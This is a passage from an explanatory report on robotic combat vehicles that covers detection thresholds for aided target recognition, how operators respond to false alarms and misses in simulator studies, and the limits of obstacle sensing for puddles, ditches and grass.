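| Total alerts | 109 | 36 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 8% | 22% |
| Checking time, one vehicle | 36 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Checking time, two vehicles | 73 minutes | 24 minutes |

A 1 percent false alarm rate sounds excellent, but 1 percent of 9,990 harmless objects is about 100 false alarms, and there are only 10 targets to find. The general formula, given by Botzer, Meyer and colleagues in *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, is:

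share of alerts that are real = (H × p) / (H × p + F × (1 − p))

H is the hit rate, F is the false alarm rate and p is the base rate, the share of examined objects that are targets. With the looser threshold, the share of detections that are targets is (0.9 × 0.001) / (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999), or about 8 percent.

The answer depends heavily on p. If 100 of the 10,000 objects were targets, 48 percent of the alerts would be real. In a laboratory test where half of the objects are targets, 99 percent of the same detector's alerts would be real at the same threshold. A vendor could quote that figure honestly, but it would be almost useless for predicting how many false alarms a unit in a nearly empty valley should expect.

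If the operator also supervises a second vehicle in similar terrain, the looser threshold sends her 218 alerts an hour, and she can check at most 180 even if she does nothing else. If she checks them in the order they arrive, she reaches about 15 of the 18 real targets among them. The stricter threshold sends her 16 real targets, and she can check all of its alerts in 24 minutes. She therefore finds fewer targets with the looser threshold, despite doing more work, because she doesn't have time to check every alert.

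With the stricter threshold, alerts from five vehicles would fill the operator's whole hour. But if driving, radio calls and planning take half of her time, she can handle the alerts from only two, and with the looser threshold she can't keep up with one. This limit is in addition to the fan-out limit set by the vehicles' need for help with driving.

Alerts also wait while the operator does other things. Robinson and colleagues ran twelve 30-minute searches with two expert operators and, in most runs, three robots. When an operator could direct the robots, an average of 1 minute 43 seconds passed between when a robot first detected an object and when the operator reviewed the picture. When the robots explored without direction and the operator only reviewed their reports, the delay was 1 minute 8 seconds. The operators weren't trying to minimize the delay, so these times don't measure how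 fast people can work, but they suggest that allowing only 20 seconds per alert will be too optimistic.

### Choosing the threshold

The best threshold depends on how common targets are and how much each outcome matters. Swets and colleagues give a rule that dates from 1954:

β = (harmless objects / targets) × (benefit of a correct rejection + cost of a false alarm) / (benefit of a hit + cost of a miss)

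β describes where to put the threshold. It is the height of the target curve divided by the height of the harmless curve at that point, so a higher β means a stricter threshold. The rule favors a looser threshold where targets are common or misses are costly, and a stricter one where targets are rare or the operator's time is scarce.

The example has 999 harmless objects for every target, so β would be 999 if both kinds of error mattered equally. With that setting, the software would raise about one false alarm an hour and report fewer than half of the targets. It would also maximize the percentage of correct decisions, which is one reason overall accuracy is a poor goal for a scouting vehicle.

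The looser threshold in the table has a β of about 7, so it is the best choice if the stakes are about 150 times as high for a target as for a harmless object. The stricter one has a β of about 33 and is best if the stakes are about 30 times as high. A commander can also compare the thresholds by their results. Each hour, the looser one finds one more target but raises 72 more false alarms, which take 24 minutes to check. That may be a good trade if the operator's only mission is scouting for tanks, but it is probably a bad one if the operator is also steering a supply vehicle through a village.

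Scurich calls the acceptable balance between the two errors an inherently subjective value judgment. The commander should therefore make that judgment, with advice from engineers on what the detector can do. The formula also assumes that every false alarm is equally harmful, which stops being true when the operator has little capacity left. The first false alarm in an hour takes only 20 seconds of her time, but the hundredth may delay her response to a stuck vehicle.

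Letting operators adjust the threshold themselves may not work well, even though they know the situation best, because people tend to set thresholds badly. In the first of two experiments by Botzer and colleagues, 72 engineering students set the threshold of an alert for faulty products. All the students knew how common faults were and what each outcome was worth. One group also saw the hit and false alarm rates, and another saw how likely a fault was with and without an alert. No group in either experiment set thresholds optimally, though people who saw these likelihoods came closest. The paper also cites a 1998 study by Lehto and colleagues in which people moved the threshold in the wrong direction about 30 percent of the time.

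The result supports showing the expected effect of any threshold setting on the operator control unit, in terms such as "36 alerts an hour, about 8 of them real", although students inspecting imaginary products are in a very different situation from soldiers under fire. But this forecast requires a base rate, and nobody knows in advance how many real targets are in the area. A few settings that the soldiers' unit has already tested for different missions are probably safer than a slider.

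### Reports from robots underground

Team MARBLE, mostly from the University of Colorado Boulder, relied on a human check in the underground competition's 2019 tunnel event. Ohradzansky and colleagues report that the team scored 17 objects over four runs, but 8 of these had first arrived with the wrong location and scored only after the supervisor corrected it. The team also submitted 7 reports that matched no real object.

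The wrong locations came from errors in aligning each robot with the course at the entrance. In the worst case, one robot's map was tilted up or down by about four degrees relative to another's. At 100 meters from the entrance, this shifts an object's mapped position about seven meters vertically, which is too far to score. A detector test that counts only hits and false alarms would not reveal this problem, but an army that sends a target's coordinates to its artillery depends on the same calculation of location.

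The supervisor could more easily correct the locations than catch every false alarm. He or she could compare a report with the map and the robot's path, but 7 of the 24 submitted reports were still false. The rules may have encouraged some of these, because teams could submit up to 40 reports for 20 hidden objects, so a doubtful report carried little penalty.

At the 2021 final, the team scored 18 of 40 objects. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023) reports that the team's robots came near 25 objects and that the supervisor scored seven by looking at video from the robots. The team added the video, which ran at one image per second, during the event after noticing spare radio capacity. It let the supervisor spot objects sooner or find ones that the detector had missed. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022) reports that the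 winning team's supervisor also identified an object by watching the image streams. If alerts take up all of the operator's attention, nobody can watch the video for objects the software missed.

### Ways to send fewer alerts

A stricter threshold is the simplest remedy. It requires no new equipment, and in the example it saves 24 minutes an hour. However, the extra targets it misses are likely to be distant, camouflaged or half-hidden, because such targets tend to get low scores. These are also the targets the operator is least likely to notice in the video.

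Confirming detections across frames removes errors that don't persist, such as a shadow that briefly resembles a person. Team MARBLE required a run of consistent detections before a robot filed a report. This let the team change the false alarm rate for each robot and event without retraining the detector. Confirmation doesn't help much with a rock that looks like a tank in every frame, and it can discard a real target that appears only briefly. *UAVs Beneath the Surface* describes a target being missed this way at the 2021 final.

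According to that 2022 paper, a drone detected a phone in one image while its camera was pointed into a shaft, but its software discarded the detection because it required four.

A second sensor can also confirm a detection. Suppose two sensors each have a 90 percent hit rate and a 1 percent false-alarm rate, and their errors are unrelated. If the software requires both to agree, it reports about eight of the ten targets with only one false alarm an hour. If either is enough, it reports nearly all ten, with about 200 false alarms an hour. Real sensors do less well when they share a weakness. For example, a sheet of warm, tank-shaped scrap metal may fool both a thermal camera and an ordinary one. Requiring agreement also loses targets that only one sensor can pick up. *CERBERUS* (2022) reports that cameras were poor at recognizing phones in the earlier underground events, so each robot could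 also report a phone's Bluetooth signal. A rule that required both would have rejected phones detected only by Bluetooth.

Software that grades alerts by confidence can keep the weaker ones without interrupting the operator with them. In the example, it could send the 36 stronger alerts immediately and put the other 73 in a list for quiet periods. The list would contain one real target, which the operator might not reach in time. *An Addendum to NeBula* (2025) describes a similar approach by Team CoSTAR, which also competed underground. The team's software ranked reports by the detector's score, how well the color and size matched, and how often the object had appeared, so that the supervisor saw the most likely targets first. Before ranking, it removed objects of the wrong color or size. Such filtering works well for a red backpack but could reject a real target covered by mud or camouflage.

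Grouping detections keeps the operator from checking the same object several times. At the 2021 final, Team MARBLE's base station merged reports of the same type that lay within three meters of each other and showed repeats in gray. Such a rule could merge two soldiers standing close together into one alert, and a map error of seven meters would leave duplicates on the screen. Merging can also hide the best evidence. In another case from *UAVs Beneath the Surface*, the software combined a real object with many false detections and sent the wrong picture, so the operator could not tell what the object was.

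Teams usually combine these methods. In the 2020 urban event, Team CoSTAR's operator failed to identify some real objects in time because they were mixed in with hundreds of false ones. *Early Recall, Late Precision* (2022) reports how later filtering affected data from three robots at the final. The detectors produced 479 false objects. Processing on the robots cut these to 113, and processing at the base station cut them to 48. All four real objects remained, and the operator rejected every false one. About 8 percent of the reports that reached the operator were real, as in the worked example, but the operator had only 52 to check. However, four real objects are too few to show that the filtering is safe, because a process that lost one real object in ten would still keep all four about two times in three.

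A second person can screen alerts before they reach the operator. If the screener passes nine in ten of the real targets and rejects nine in ten of the false alarms, the 109 alerts fall to about 18, which the operator can check in six minutes. The screener still spends 36 minutes an hour checking alerts and misses nearly one more target, and each alert arrives later. This may suit a unit whose vehicles share one screener, but it uses some of the manpower the vehicles were supposed to save.

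The benefit also depends on the screener's skill. Deza, Surana and Eckstein (2019), in *Assessment of Faster R-CNN in Man-Machine collaborative search*, had 120 people search pictures for armed figures, with and without a detector's help. The detector reduced people's false alarms but did not significantly improve their d′. People who had found fewer targets than the detector when working alone did not outperform it even with its help. A weak screener could therefore remove real targets that the software had found. Even a threshold that is right in theory can also fail in practice because of how operators behave after seeing many false alarms.

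### Target recognition on the move

In the summer of 2020, soldiers at Fort Carson, Colorado, tried out experimental robotic combat vehicles that the Army had converted from M113 troop carriers. Brigadier General Ross Coffman, who led the Army's work on new combat vehicles, told reporters that the aided target recognition worked well when the vehicle was stationary. When the vehicle moved, the weapon and its sights bounced too much for the software to get a clear picture, according to Breaking Defense's *Robots & Puddles*. AFCEA's *Manned-Unmanned Teaming Passes Experimental Muster* reports that Coffman also called one of the recognition systems "a leap-ahead". Both articles are press accounts of a briefing, and neither gives hit or false alarm rates.

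Bouncing could make the detector much less accurate. Suppose it reduces d′ from 3.6 to 2.6. If the unit keeps the false alarm rate at 1 percent, the hit rate falls from 90 to about 61 percent. If it loosens the threshold to keep the hit rate at 90 percent, false alarms rise from 100 an hour to more than 900, which would take over five hours to check. A threshold that suits a parked vehicle may therefore be useless once the vehicle is moving.

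Engineers have also worked on steadying the weapon. The U.S. Army's *Army Armaments Center develops new counter-UAS capability* reports promising test results for a remote weapon station that can hit small moving targets while its own vehicle is moving. The station uses fire control software and the vehicle's sensors to keep the gun on a drone. This addresses the bouncing that Coffman described, but aiming at a known target is a different task from identifying one, such as telling a tank from a tractor.

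Other researchers are trying to remove the effect of motion in software. *Decoupled Motion Representation Learning for Moving Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026) separates the scene movement caused by the camera from the movement of the target. In its example images, the method suppresses false alarms caused by camera motion and still finds faint targets that other methods miss. We can't tell from example images how often it would fail on a vehicle crossing ruts. Such software also has to run on the vehicle, and *YOLOatr* (2025) presents a thermal detector designed for the limited computing power on board.

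Training data is another obstacle, because a tank looks different from the ground than from a drone. Breaking Defense's *BAE to debut AI-powered target recognition on Bradley, AMPVs* (2025) quotes an executive at the arms company BAE Systems as saying that the Army's existing models had learned from overhead views and needed retraining for ground vehicles. BAE was about to try its own system, trained on simulated scenes, in two Army exercises. The executive said that soldiers with target recognition always did better than soldiers without it, but the article gives no measurements to support this. Training also takes time, even for one type of target. ExecutiveGov's *Army Deploys AI to Identify Tanks in Next-Gen C2 Prototype Experiments* reports that the commander of the 4th Infantry Division said his unit had spent a week training models to recognize tanks for an exercise.

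The Army's own accounts also give few figures. The U.S. Army's *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS* quotes a squad leader who called target recognition on small drones "a game changer". For ground vehicles, *Army researchers modernize breaching for ground platforms through AI-enabled explosive hazard detection* (Lafontaine, 2026) describes a set of sensors that the Army demonstrated in April 2026 and has fitted to a military vehicle, a robot dog and an eight-wheeled carrier. The software reports explosive hazards in real time. The team still had to show that the system works in other climates and in sand, snow, foliage and different soils, the conditions most likely to change its false alarm rate.

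The Fort Knox vehicle spotted a possible target while climbing a hill, which is better evidence that detection on the move is now possible, although there are no published figures on its reliability. A unit that receives such a vehicle should measure hits and false alarms separately for driving and standing still, and set a threshold for each. Until it has those figures, it is safer to have the vehicle halt and scan at important points, although each halt takes time and may leave the vehicle exposed.

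## How operators respond to false alarms and missed targets

Suppose the operator in the valley has checked eleven alerts and found only tractors, sheds and warm rocks, but the twelfth is a tank. How soon she looks at it depends partly on what she has come to expect after the first eleven. If the software misses a tank in plain view, she may also start to doubt that an area without alerts is clear.

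### Compliance and reliance

Compliance is the tendency to act when an alert sounds, for example by enlarging the picture. Reliance is the tendency not to act while no alert sounds, for example by not watching the hillside while steering around a tree. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler use these definitions in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* to test whether the two responses are independent.

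Meyer suggested in 2001 and 2004 that false alarms and misses have separate effects. False alarms should reduce compliance, making the operator slower or less accurate at the task the alerts support. Misses should reduce reliance, so the operator spends more time watching the sensor picture and does worse at other tasks.

An ideal operator would judge an alert by the share of alerts that are real, and the absence of an alert by the share of unmarked objects that are harmless. With the looser threshold in the valley example, most alerts are false, so she should check each one before acting on it. But only one of the 9,891 unmarked objects is a target, and the false alarms give her no reason to search the unmarked objects herself.

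Real operators seem to be less selective. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (2005), Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked people's eyes in drone simulations with alerts that were right 60 percent of the time. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley reported in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006) that frequent false alarms drew attention away from other tasks and to the raw data, although only misses should have had that effect. That experiment had too little statistical power to settle the matter, so they ran another and published it in a journal in 2007.

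### Do false alarms damage both?

Thirty-two students at the University of Illinois used a joystick to track a moving target while they monitored a gauge for failures. Reading the gauge took mental arithmetic, because they had to combine the readings from a bar and a needle and compare the result with a safe range. The gauge failed in 40 of the 80 scored trials.

One group had no aid, and another had a perfect one. A third group's aid signaled all 40 failures but also raised 32 false alarms. A fourth group's aid raised no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Both imperfect aids were therefore correct in 60 percent of trials. The researchers told participants which kind of error to expect.

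False alarms reduced compliance. People with the false-alarm-prone aid took 1.69 seconds to respond after a correct alert, compared with 0.41 seconds for those with the perfect aid and 0.37 seconds for those with the miss-prone one. They were also worse at telling failures from normal readings, with a d′ of 2.04, compared with 2.61 with the miss-prone aid and 3.03 with no aid.

Dixon and colleagues measured reliance by joystick errors before any failure or alert in each trial, when people who trusted the aid to catch failures could ignore the gauge. The average error was 243 with the false-alarm-prone aid and 182 with the miss-prone one, compared with 98 to 131 in the other two groups. The difference between the two imperfect aids was not significant, so false alarms were clearly worse than misses only for the gauge task. However, false alarms also harmed the joystick task, even though the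 aid that produced them never missed a failure.

The cause is less clear. The false-alarm-prone aid sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, and the miss-prone one in 8. An operator who expects an alert nine times out of ten has good reason to read the gauge in advance, even if she fully trusts that silence means nothing is wrong. Dixon and colleagues list this preparation as a possible explanation, along with distraction by the sound and a general loss of trust in the aid. If distraction is the problem, quieter alerts may be enough, but restoring trust probably requires fewer false alarms.

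Misses may also affect both reliance and compliance. In another experiment, with aids between 55 and 100 percent reliable, misses greatly reduced reliance and slightly reduced compliance, while false alarms greatly reduced compliance and slightly reduced reliance. Meyer's distinction therefore better describes the main effect of each type of error than its full effect.

### A gunner with perfect cues

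A gunner who also operates a robot divides attention among more tasks than Dixon's students did. Chen and Terrence studied this combination in two simulator experiments, reported in 2007 and 2008. Chen's *Effectiveness of Concurrent Performance of Military and Robotics Tasks* describes both.

The 20 students in the first experiment defended a simulated tank as it traveled 4.3 kilometers in about 15 minutes. Ten enemy soldiers and ten civilians were scattered along the route. The students had to fire on the soldiers and report the civilians aloud. At the same time, they looked for targets with a robot, which they either teleoperated or supervised as it drove itself. They also answered a spoken question every 33 seconds, such as where an enemy was in relation to the robot.

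The target cues came through a belt with eight vibrating units around the waist. A target directly behind the gunner made the unit at the spine vibrate, and the vibration moved around the body as the gunner turned the turret. In some missions, an icon beside a small diagram of the tank showed the target's direction. The cues marked every enemy soldier and never gave a false alarm, but they did not mark civilians.

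Gunners found significantly more enemy soldiers with cues than without them. They also found more targets while teleoperating the robot, answered more questions correctly and reported lower workload. Chen suggests that gunners knew from the cues when to turn from the robot to the gun, so they no longer had to keep searching around the tank.

Gunners noticed only 28 percent of the civilians when they had cues, compared with 45 percent without them. Even a perfect target detector can therefore make a gunner less aware of what it does not mark. This is a serious problem if an unarmed person is standing near the target.

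### The same job with unreliable cues

For the second experiment, reported in *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance of Gunner's and Robotic Operator's Tasks*, Chen and Terrence (2008) recruited 24 students. Half received cues that marked all ten enemy soldiers but also gave eight false alarms. The other half received cues that gave no false alarms but marked only two of the ten soldiers. Both sets of cues were 60 percent reliable, and the researchers told participants that the cues were unreliable. Everyone completed three missions, one of which required them only to watch the robot's video and report targets.

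The table gives average scores in percent. The first figure in each cell is for cues prone to false alarms, and the second is for cues prone to misses.

| Task | Watching the robot's video | Supervising a semiautonomous robot | Teleoperating the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy soldiers near the tank | 78 / 61 | 55 / 53 | 64 / 50 |
| Civilians near the tank | 33 / 58 | 44 / 47 | 32 / 41 |
| Targets seen through the robot | 91 / 91 | 64 / 74 | 77 / 64 |
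| Spoken questions | 80 / 87 | 77 / 81 | 78 / 81 |

Gunners with perfect cues found more than 84 percent of enemy soldiers. Cues prone to false alarms also marked every enemy soldier, so gunners who followed all of them should have done as well. Gunners with these cues averaged about 66 percent, which suggests that they disregarded some correct cues or responded too late. Gunners with miss-prone cues averaged about 55 percent, and they must have found most of these soldiers without help from the cues.

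In this experiment alone, gunners' performance on enemy soldiers did not differ significantly between the two kinds of cue. When Chen added comparable missions from the first experiment, gunners did significantly better with false-alarm-prone cues than with miss-prone ones. Teleoperation was also significantly better with false-alarm-prone cues. Misses were therefore more harmful than false alarms in some of the hardest work, contrary to what Dixon and colleagues had found overall.

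The type of robot task affected workload more clearly than the type of cue did. NASA-TLX scores averaged 61 for watching video, 70 for using a semiautonomous robot, and 78 for teleoperation.

Every mission in the second experiment included cues, so the experiment can't show whether a gunner is better off with a 60 percent reliable detector than with none. A 2005 literature review by Wickens and Dixon estimated that an aid is worse than no aid when its reliability falls below about 70 percent. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) still cites a threshold of 70 to 75 percent.

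That rule works poorly when targets are rare, because a detector can then classify nearly every object correctly even though most of its alerts are false. Soldiers in the field could have much better reason to doubt an alert than the students in the gunnery experiment, where 10 of the 18 false-alarm-prone cues were real.

### Who copes better with which error

Individual results varied widely around the averages. Before the second experiment, participants completed a 21-item questionnaire about how well they focus and switch their attention. Chen and Terrence split them at the median into groups with high and low attentional control.

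In data from one study's appendix, people with low attentional control found an average of 73 percent of enemy soldiers with false-alarm-prone cues but only 50 percent with miss-prone cues. People with high attentional control found about 60 and 62 percent respectively. On the robot task, the low group also did better with false-alarm-prone cues and the high group with miss-prone ones.

Chen and Terrence think that people who struggled to do several tasks at once relied on whatever cues they had. This helped when the cues marked every soldier but hurt when they marked only two out of ten. With miss-prone cues, these people did worse as the robot task got harder, finding 60 percent of soldiers while watching video but 40 percent while teleoperating. People who were better at multitasking found 60 to 64 percent in all three missions, probably because they kept searching for themselves. With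 false-alarm-prone cues, however, their self-reliance led them to ignore useful alerts.

The sample is too small to support assigning soldiers to detectors by attentional control. Only 5 of the 12 people with false-alarm-prone cues had low attentional control, and one of them found every enemy soldier in all three missions. Without that person, the average for the low-control group falls from 73 to 66 percent. For people with high attentional control, the 2008 report describes better gunnery with miss-prone cues, while Chen's later chapter describes similar gunnery with both types of cue, which fits the averages better.

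Participants who scored higher on tests of spatial ability, such as comparing rotated cubes, found more enemy soldiers in both experiments, and their advantage was especially large when the cues were prone to false alarms. In the first experiment, perfect cues helped participants with lower spatial ability teleoperate about as well as the others. Selecting operators for spatial ability may therefore matter less with a good detector and more with a poor one.

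How much people say they trust the software only weakly predicts whether they will follow it. The high and low attentional control groups rated their trust about equally but used the cues very differently. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.45 between trust and compliance with automated advice, which leaves about 80 percent of the variation in compliance unexplained.

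Self-confidence may also affect how operators respond. Lee and Moray found in 1994 that people tended to work manually when they had more confidence in themselves than trust in the automation. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (2024) cites newer research in which confident people may have been better at matching their trust to what the automation could do. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) examines whether personal traits can predict how someone's trust will change when reliability falls below 70 percent. Until such predictions work for trained crews, a unit can learn more by watching each operator use the actual detector.

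### What frequent false alarms do to behavior

Slower responses may be the earliest sign that an operator is losing confidence in the alerts. She still opens every alert, but she finishes what she is doing first, or looks twice before deciding. The log should record when each alert appeared, when she opened it and when she decided. If the time from appearance to decision increases over a mission, she may have lost confidence in the alerts or may just be busy. To distinguish the two, analysts should compare these delays with her response times to radio calls over the same period. If she slows down only on alerts, false alarms are the more likely cause.

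Next, the operator may leave alerts unopened or dismiss them too quickly to have examined the picture. A low opening rate is not necessarily bad, because she may be sorting alerts well from the small picture or the location. In that case she might open nine in ten real alerts and one in ten false ones. If she opens half of each, she is ignoring alerts indiscriminately and will miss half of the real targets. To tell these cases apart, someone has to establish afterwards which alerts were real, which is easy on a range with planted targets and often impossible in combat.

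Some alerts are correct when issued but no longer true when the operator checks them. *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* (2026) points out that when a driver is warned very early, the danger is more likely to disappear. Similarly, a soldier may step behind a wall before the operator opens the picture. The operator will count this as a false alarm even though the software was right, so the log should keep the original image.

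An operator who rechecks everything behaves differently from one who ignores alerts, and she may look careful. She enlarges each picture, swings the camera around and keeps studying the terrain after the alert has gone. The log will show many camera movements and zooms while no alert is active. It may also show drawbacks, such as a longer wait each time the vehicle stops and needs help. Missed targets can also produce this pattern, so analysts need to check which errors preceded it.

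Finally, the operator may switch the aid off. The operator control unit can record when she does this, mutes the sound, closes the alert window or sets a stricter threshold, but trials also need an observer to note actions such as covering a loudspeaker with a hand. People in the mine-detection industry have reported widespread disuse of target recognition systems. Once the aid is off, the log contains no further alerts, so a summary of response times could look better. Analysts should therefore report how long the aid was on alongside every other measure.

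### When false alarms do less harm

False alarms matter less when they are easy to check. Dixon's students had to do arithmetic to verify an alert, whereas Chen and Terrence's gunners only had to turn the viewfinder and look. This may be one reason false alarms did more overall harm in Dixon's study than in Chen and Terrence's. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* (2025) argues that for software that checks pills, a false alarm may be a minor disruption, while a miss could result in a patient getting the wrong drug. It also cites research in which false alarms usually reduced trust less than misses did.

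A 2023 experiment at Dalhousie University in Canada found no effect of the false alarm rate on trust in target recognition software. Fifty students searched 340 sonar images for mines, with advice from the software and from a supposed human teammate whose advice the researchers had programmed. The software was wrong in about 31 percent of trials for both groups of students. One group received false alarms in 25 percent of trials and misses in 5.6 percent, and the other group received the reverse.

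Students' trust in the software fell over the session, with no significant difference between the group whose software gave more false alarms and the group whose software gave fewer. But students in the group with fewer false alarms trusted their teammate more, and only they became more confident in themselves.

The students in the Dalhousie study received no feedback during the main task, so they may have mistaken many false alarms for real mines. An operator who enlarges a picture and sees a tractor knows the alert was false. Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, cite earlier work in which errors on easy targets were especially damaging to trust. The Dalhousie results also cover only questionnaire ratings, so they do not show whether the students continued to follow the alerts.

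Feedback does not necessarily make trust more accurate. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (2025), participants learned immediately whether each answer was right. Their performance rose and fell with the automation's reliability, but their trust fell whether reliability was increasing or decreasing.

Research on driving is also mixed. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026), participants ignored warnings in both the high- and low-reliability conditions of an experiment that included false alarms. The article cites earlier simulator studies in which compliance stayed about the same at different false alarm rates. In one of them, false alarms helped because drivers who had learned to ignore the system were less affected when it missed a hazard. This helps only if the driver can still find the hazard alone, which may be too difficult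 for someone supervising a distant vehicle through a camera.

In a recent study, Smith and colleagues analyzed data from 36 trained service members who searched sonar images over more than 24 hours awake. The participants searched once without target cues while alert, then three times with imperfect cues as they grew more tired. Their detection accuracy with the cues remained stable, but they came to trust the cues less, and their confidence matched their accuracy less closely.

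This is encouraging for detection, but it does not prove that the cues protected performance from fatigue, because nobody did the task tired and without cues. Trust may also have fallen because participants had seen more errors by the later sessions. The loss of accurate confidence is itself a problem for a vehicle crew, because a commander can't give an operator's "probably a tank" the same weight at the end of a long night as it had that morning.

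None of these recent experiments combines gunnery, a robot and spoken questions as Chen and Terrence did. The difference they found between people with high and low attentional control still needs a larger test with soldiers.

### What helps operators cope

Telling operators how often the software errs is easy, but it seems to change their attitude more than their skill. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias of an Automated Target Recognition System*, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) had 70 people search sonar images, half of which contained a mine. The software was right 83 percent of the time. In one block, it gave false alarms on 12 percent of the empty images and missed 22 percent of the mines; in another, the rates were 24 and 10 percent.

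Participants who knew the false alarm rate trusted the software more. They were also about equally willing to report a mine in both blocks, whereas uninformed participants reported mines more readily when the software reported one. But informed participants were no better at telling mines from clutter. With the software, participants were right 81 to 82 percent of the time on average, compared with 84 percent in their second block without it.

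How researchers or trainers express the error rate also matters. The script gave false alarm rates of 12 or 24 percent of trials, but those were percentages of the empty images, so the true rates across all trials were 6 and 12 percent. A clearer figure would be the share of alerts that were real, which was 87 percent in one block and 79 percent in the other. In the valley, that share is only 8 percent with the looser threshold, so telling the operator this figure might reasonably make them trust each alert less. Dixon and colleagues also told their participants what errors to expect, and false alarms still slowed them.

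Less evidence supports training with realistic errors. Chen and Terrence recommend teaching operators what the automation can and cannot do, but none of the experiments described here compared people who practiced with an aid that made realistic errors to people who practiced with a perfect one. The evidence is stronger for practicing the underlying task. Knocton and colleagues found that accuracy rose from 70 percent in the first block without the software to 84 percent in the second.

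Until someone tests the idea properly, a sensible exercise would use the share of false alerts that the unit expects in the field and include some missed targets, especially while the vehicle needs help. An operator trained on a screen where half the alerts are real will be poorly prepared for one where eleven in twelve are false. Afterwards, instructors could use the log to show her which real targets she dismissed and which she found without an alert.

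Operators who can see the raw imagery can correct the software, but checking takes time. In the 2006 experiment, where the gauge was always visible, people with the miss-prone aid reported 95 percent of the failures it missed, while people with the false-alarm-prone aid wrongly accepted 35 percent of its false alarms. Both groups did worse at tracking than people with a perfect aid. A cropped picture in each alert, as in the Fort Knox test, should make checking faster, but the operator also needs to see the surroundings. In one experiment, 115 airport security screeners missed more knives when an explosives detector marked the wrong part of the X-ray image. A box around a tractor could similarly draw an operator's attention away from a tank beside it.

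Touch cues suit a job in which the eyes are already busy. In the first gunnery experiment, 65 percent of participants relied mostly or entirely on the tactile belt, and 15 percent on the icons. In the second, where the cues were unreliable, 41 percent favored the belt and 36 percent the icons. People with lower spatial ability tended to prefer the icons, so offering both seems safer than choosing one for everyone. Neither experiment included missions with icons alone, so the results can't show how much of the benefit came from touch.

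Tactile cues also have a disadvantage. Participants noticed the fewest civilians when they had the belt without the icons, perhaps because they had less reason to look at the gunnery screen. The belt did not prevent the effects of false alarms either. In the second experiment, people with high attentional control missed about four in ten enemy soldiers, even though they could feel a cue for every one.

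## Deciding how closely people must follow the vehicle

The operator in the valley can check target alerts only while the vehicle avoids hazards on its own. If it drives into the stream, someone has to notice, stop it and probably pull it out, and the operator may be kilometers away. In many trials, people have therefore followed the vehicle closely, and in one they rode inside it. How close they need to be depends on which hazards the vehicle can detect, how far ahead it detects them and how fast it moves.

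### How the vehicle finds obstacles

A laser ranging sensor, known as ladar or lidar, sends out pulses of light and times their return to measure the distance to whatever reflected them. Thousands of these measurements form a rough three-dimensional model of the ground. A pair of cameras mounted side by side can also measure distance. Software finds the same feature in both pictures and calculates its distance from the shift in its position between them, which is smaller for features farther away. Two thermal cameras can do the same at night.

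The software then has to determine where the vehicle can go. The simplest method is geometric. It compares the heights of neighboring points, marks any step too high to climb or slope too steep to cross, and plans a path around the marked areas.

This works better when the measurements are closely spaced. The National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) describes the ladar on the Army's XUV, which took a grid of 180 by 32 measurements 20 times a second. It had a maximum range of 50 meters but worked best within 20. Its angular resolution was 9 milliradians, or about 18 centimeters at 20 meters and 45 centimeters at 50. A rock 30 centimeters high might register in one or two rows of measurements at 20 meters, and in one or none at 50. The vehicles in DARPA's RACER program carry several lidars along with radar and stereo and infrared cameras,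 according to Army Technology, but an object still registers in fewer measurements when it is farther away.

### Hazards the sensors miss or misjudge

Low objects are hard to detect in time to brake or steer around them. In 2002 the National Research Council wrote that existing technology was very unreliable at detecting anything on the road smaller than a vehicle in time. At highway speed, a vehicle would have to detect a 30-centimeter-wide object from more than 100 meters away. Vehicles go more slowly off the road, but a rock there may be half-hidden in grass.

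Ditches are harder still, because they don't rise above the ground. From a distance, the sensor's only clue is a thin gap between the near edge and whatever part of the far side is visible. The angles are roughly:

rock: height / distance

ditch: sensor height × ditch width / distance²

With a sensor 1.5 meters above flat ground, a rock 30 centimeters high covers 15 milliradians at 20 meters. A ditch 60 centimeters wide covers about 2 milliradians at that distance, far less than the spacing of the XUV's measurements, and reaches 9 milliradians only at about 10 meters. Doubling the distance halves the angle for the rock but quarters it for the ditch. *Negative Obstacle Detection System*, from Carnegie Mellon's robotics center, NREC, says that detecting holes and ditches at the ranges vehicles need is nearly impossible with ladar and difficult with cameras.

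At Fort Carson in the summer of 2020, the Army's experimental robotic combat vehicles were fairly good at finding and avoiding rocks, stumps and fallen logs. But Major Corey Wallace told reporters that a robot could not distinguish a puddle two inches deep from "a Marianas Trench", Breaking Defense reports. Jeffery Langhout, who directed the Army's Ground Vehicle Systems Center, said that no available sensor could distinguish a small puddle from one eight feet deep.

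After rain, the vehicle will keep stopping if its software treats every puddle as an obstacle, but it may eventually sink if the software treats them all as safe. Asking the operator may not help, because her video shows the same flat surface, while a person beside the puddle can test it with a stick.

Soft ground causes similar trouble, because distance measurements show the surface's shape but little about its strength. *satellite help for robo cars* (2004), a blog post, describes an Army proposal to load the vehicle with satellite images in visible, infrared and other wavelengths. These would help a soldier plot a route over solid earth instead of mud or piles of rocks, but heavy rain can make the images outdated within hours.

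The vehicle may avoid vegetation it could easily drive through. The National Research Council describes a vehicle weaving across an open field because its software treated each clump of grass as an obstacle. Ignoring grass is also risky. Army researcher Phil Osteen pointed out in an Autonomous Vehicle International article that tall grass can hide obstacles and holes. Letting the vehicle drive through more vegetation reduces unnecessary stops but increases dangerous misses, a tradeoff that also applies to target alarms.

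### Why these limits bring people close

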